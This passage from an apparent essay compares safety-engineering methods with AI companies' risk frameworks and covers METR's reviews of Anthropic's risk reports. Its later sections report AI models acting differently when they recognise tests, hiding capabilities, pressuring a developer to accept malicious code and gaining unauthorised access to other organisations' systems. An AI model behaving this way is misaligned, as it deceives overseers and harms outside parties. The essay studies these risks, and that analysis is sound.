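| The ability to speed up AI research | A common cause, because it could increase all the other dangerous capabilities |
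| Reward hacking or distributional shift | A general class of deviation, like "more" or "reverse" in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) |
| A capability test | The analysis of a safety element out of context |

The match is inexact for particular risks. A burst engine is dangerous in any aircraft, but a model that can act autonomously might use that ability to draw cats or to search for signs of cancer. McDermid and colleagues therefore think nobody can judge the risk without knowing the application. A threshold may also depend on an unstated context. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, observe that a model can help a novice make a weapon only if there is a novice who wants one and can get the materials.

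Deviations are harder still, because a HAZOP team can discuss "more pressure" using plant drawings that give the intended pressure, while an analyst considering "reward hacking" in a general-purpose model has no such drawing. The paper describes this part of its proposal as speculative. The method works better once the model has an application. Developers who trained a driving model in France and want to use it in Germany can ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

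The importance of a failure rate also depends on how much harm each failure does. In tests, "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, often succeed in tens of percent of attempts, while safety engineers may aim for one failure in a million. That gap alone doesn't show how dangerous a model is, because a successful jailbreak could produce anything from a rude poem to a usable weapon design.

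Google DeepMind's framework also proposed a safety case showing that incidents would stay below a set number. For a biological attack, any number above zero seems too high. McDermid and colleagues suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act. This makes sense if there are several safeguards, each backing up the one before it, and they do not miss the same threats. They might miss the same threats if a company built them all from the same underlying model.

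### An operational domain for one use of a model

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf proposes restoring the missing context by defining an operational domain for each use, as developers of self-driving cars do. She argues that it would be unproductive to first evaluate a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Her domains have five categories, which the table lists for the model that advises plant operators.

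| Category | The plant adviser | A hazard to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Advice during a pressure emergency | The model recommends keeping valve Y shut |
| Users | Operators with 30 seconds to act | An operator follows wrong advice without checking it |
| Vector (where a problem can enter) | Sensor readings that a program passes to the model | A broken sensor reads 0.4 bar and the model reasons from that figure |
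| Protected characteristics | The operator's first language | The model misunderstands a question in imperfect English |
| Assets | The vessel, the staff and the plant's manuals | Someone alters a manual that the model consults |

The exercise is useful because it identifies hazards that a general chemistry test would miss, and the plant's engineers can write requirements for them. For example, they might require that the adviser never recommend keeping valve Y shut at 2.6 bar or more. An ordinary program can enforce this by blocking such advice.

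Khlaaf wants assessors to go through all the subcategories and consider how they interact, which is a lot of work. Her starting lists contain 8 kinds of user, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which gives 6,384 combinations for one application. A sensible team would skip most of them, but it would need a reason for each omission.

The risk rating in Khlaaf's own worked entry is also open to question. The entry concerns a model that may miss skin cancer in people with darker skin because its training data include too few of them. She rates the risk "2B", meaning critical and probable, but the paper leaves estimating likelihood out of its scope, so it gives no basis for "probable". "Critical" is debatable too, since a missed cancer can kill and her scale puts death in the highest category, "catastrophic".

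A domain is also harder to enforce for a language model than for a car, because the model accepts any text, and a filter that recognises off-topic questions may itself be a trained model. Even a perfectly enforced domain at the plant would not restrict how the same model is used elsewhere, including by someone who stole its parameters. Khlaaf's proposal therefore suits the company that deploys a model much better than the company that trains one.

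### Bloomfield and Rushby's four questions

In November 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby presented their criticisms to AI developers at a conference on safety frameworks organised by Britain's AI Safety Institute. They grouped the criticisms under four questions that engineers ask about any critical system.

The question "What is the system?" is about where the system's boundaries lie. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that developers examine the model and leave out the people and services around it. At the plant, the system includes the operators, the program that passes on sensor readings, and the supplier who replaces the model with a newer version one weekend.

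How good a system has to be is partly a political question, because the answer depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the frameworks concentrate on malicious users and catastrophes without explaining how those cases were chosen. They want developers to analyse representative uses as well, since a small risk can become intolerable when millions of people face it. If one conversation in ten million led to an injury, a billion conversations a day would lead to 100 injuries a day.

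Their third question is how developing a critical system should differ from developing an ordinary one. They argue that trying harder with everyday methods is not enough when the target is one failure in a billion hours. Engineers normally surround a weak component with independent checks, but Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of this in the frameworks they examined. The main remedy there was to adjust the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

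Answering the last question, "How much should we trust it?", requires estimating how safe the system is and saying how confident anyone can be in that estimate. In their view, random testing and red teaming give very low confidence because no theory connects what testers measured, such as 300 refusals of dangerous requests, to what users need to know, such as how the model will answer requests people invent next month.

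The criticism about independent checks seems a little harsh, because McDermid and colleagues describe filters in Google DeepMind's framework and a hierarchy of controls at OpenAI. But a filter that is a trained model is not the "highly assured" guard that Bloomfield and Rushby mean, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer no simple rule for telling a chemistry student's question from a poisoner's. The plant adviser is an easier case because its most dangerous advice concerns a valve and a number, which a simple rule could check.

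They are also only partly satisfied with "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal from AI researchers to combine a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a program that checks one against the other. By their count, it covers three of the eight steps. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis or checking that the requirements are right, the steps they consider most likely to fail.

### York's BIG argument

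Researchers at the University of York have tried to fit upstream and downstream work into one safety case. They call it the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Habli and colleagues divide it into four linked parts:

- **Ethics.** The benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. At the chemical plant, this would cover neighbours who share the danger but not the profits.
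- **System.** The whole system is safe enough, both inside its intended operating context and when it strays outside.
- **Purpose-specific model.** A model trained for one task meets its safety requirements. This part follows AMLAS, York's six-stage method.
- **General-purpose model.** For each dangerous capability, either the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or specific controls reduce the risk.

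The links matter more than the boxes. Habli and colleagues illustrate them with the sepsis model and its sudden large changes in drug dose. Its developers traced this hazard to the training process and added a penalty to the loss function:

λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

V is the change in dose, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changes of up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute carry no penalty, and beyond that the penalty rises with the size of the change. After retraining, the share of patients for whom the model recommended large changes fell from 35% to 8%, still well above the doctors' rate. A reader can trace the argument from a patient's heartbeat to one term in a formula. Somebody still has to decide whether 8% is acceptable, and that decision belongs in the ethics and system parts.

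The part on general-purpose models is much thinner and describes such arguments as being at an early stage. It concedes that some behaviour, such as hiding capabilities during tests or undermining oversight, is worrying in any context, so developers should show with high confidence that a model does not do it. Whether the resulting system is safe can be judged later, when it is known where the system will be used. This seems a fair way to divide the work, although it remains unclear how developers would reach that high confidence.

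Habli and colleagues acknowledge the limits of safety cases in general. British nuclear operators adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed after their own accidents. Critics have found no robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork.

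### Company frameworks and the EU code

AI companies began to adopt these tools in 2023, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. Around the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to publish one. The same year, Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument for a safety case about an advanced model, which both York papers discuss:

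- **Inability.** The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control.** It might try, but existing measures would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** It could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference.** A credible AI adviser judges that it is safe.

McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully support even the argument from inability without understanding the model's internals. They are more sceptical about deference, because two models trained on the same data may share the same limitations. They like another proposal, in which the developer writes a safety case, a red team writes a "risk case" against it, and a regulator reads both.

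Anthropic piloted a risk report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low, "but not fully negligible", risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it with an internal review and an outside one, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a month-long pilot that examined the risks from AI agents the four companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this second pilot.

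The European Union has given such documents a regulatory role. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. A company that signs must assess four risks in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The code also requires the company to allocate responsibility for overseeing these risks, managing each one, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance about it. A safety engineer would recognize the last duty, which Uber's test division would not have met because it had no safety manager. However, the code lets each company set its own criteria for accepting a risk, whereas society sets that threshold in safety engineering.

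McDermid and colleagues propose a similar division of work among regulators. A maritime agency would judge a model that plans ships' routes, while a national AI regulator would watch for problems that affect several sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public test of this approach concerns the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published in August. One part assesses the risk that a model in a high-stakes setting is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

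Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, much as a safety case would. They include the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that its list of threats is sufficient. The third claim is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it:

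1. Anthropic's experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
2. Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour make it "somewhat unlikely".
3. So does a review of how the company trained the models in question.
4. Tests of the models' alignment make it unlikely.

The conclusion is stronger than any single finding that supports it, which is justified only if the findings are reasonably independent. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 10% chance that a model is misaligned in this way, and each favourable finding is three times as likely if the model is not. Four independent findings would reduce that chance to about 0.14%. But if all four would miss the problem for the same reason, they count as one, and the chance falls only to 3.6%. This might happen, for example, if a clever model behaves well whenever people are looking.

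*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. METR found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

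In Clymer's terms, METR accepted the argument from inability and doubted the arguments from control and trustworthiness. An argument from inability can be stronger than a calculation that an accident is improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core lacks enough of the right material. The reactor's design will keep this property for as long as the reactor runs. But an argument from inability about an AI model may hold only until the next release, because AI companies are working hard to remove the limits on their models.

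This has already become a problem for another part of the report, on models that could automate AI research. The blog post notes that the best of Anthropic's task-based tests had "saturated", meaning that models score so well that the tests no longer show how capable the models are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

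METR's independence and access were imperfect. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

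Aircraft makers do not publish all their evidence either, so secrecy alone does not make this weaker than traditional practice. The larger difference is that an aviation regulator can refuse a certificate, while METR can only publish its disagreement. METR also has no settled standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against using the words "verifying" and "auditing" when companies do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check. She adds that a good score on an alignment test is hard to interpret, because training may have taught the model to score well without being aligned.

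### When a model recognises a test

Cotra's last point leads to AI researchers' main reply to safety engineers, which is that classical methods assume a system has no strategy and does not know it is being tested. Valve Y, for example, opens or sticks whether or not anyone is testing it.

When a model can tell a test from real use, the effect on the statistics is easy to work out in a simple case. Let *p* be the probability that a model does something harmful in a real task, and *r* the share of tests that it recognises. Suppose that it always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise acts as it would in use. Testers will then see harmful behaviour at the rate (1 − r)p. After *n* tests without any, they can claim with 95% confidence only that

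p < 3 / (n × (1 − r))

The table gives the number of clean tests needed to support a claim of fewer than one harmful act in 1,000 tasks.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3,000 |
| 50% | 6,000 |
| 90% | 30,000 |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| All | No number is enough |

This is close to the worst case, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Nobody knows *r* or how much the suspicion affects the model's behavior. Developers can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but a model may also suspect this without writing it. In its report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

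Models' outputs in 2026 do include suspicions of being tested, and this has made improvements in their behaviour hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), the model pressured a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

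In a hypothetical example, an old model recognises 20% of tests as tests and misbehaves in 10%, while a new model recognises 84% and misbehaves in 2%. Under the assumptions above, *p* is 12.5% for both, so the new model is no safer, even though it misbehaves in a fifth as many tests.

A model's mistaken belief about a test can also cause harm directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that treats a situation as a test may therefore behave better or worse than usual, depending on the test's apparent purpose.

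American regulators caught Volkswagen's cheating after researchers measured emissions on the road. AI developers can likewise examine what models do outside planned tests, but they may miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The review found no other case as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude may share blind spots with the Claude models it was checking, a doubt that also applies to the argument from deference.

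Nuclear engineers also plan for deliberate attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "design basis threats", which specify the strongest attack that a plant must withstand. A developer could treat the model itself as such a threat and ask what harm it could do if it tried, which is close to Clymer's argument from control. This approach relies less on the model's good behaviour in tests, but the developer still has to know how capable the model is, and a model could hide that too.

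At the chemical plant, the program blocks any advice from the model to keep valve Y shut when the pressure is 2.6 bar or more. This check works whether or not the model infers that it is being tested, as long as the model cannot alter the program or the pressure reading. Nobody has an equally simple check for a model that writes software all day on a company's computers.
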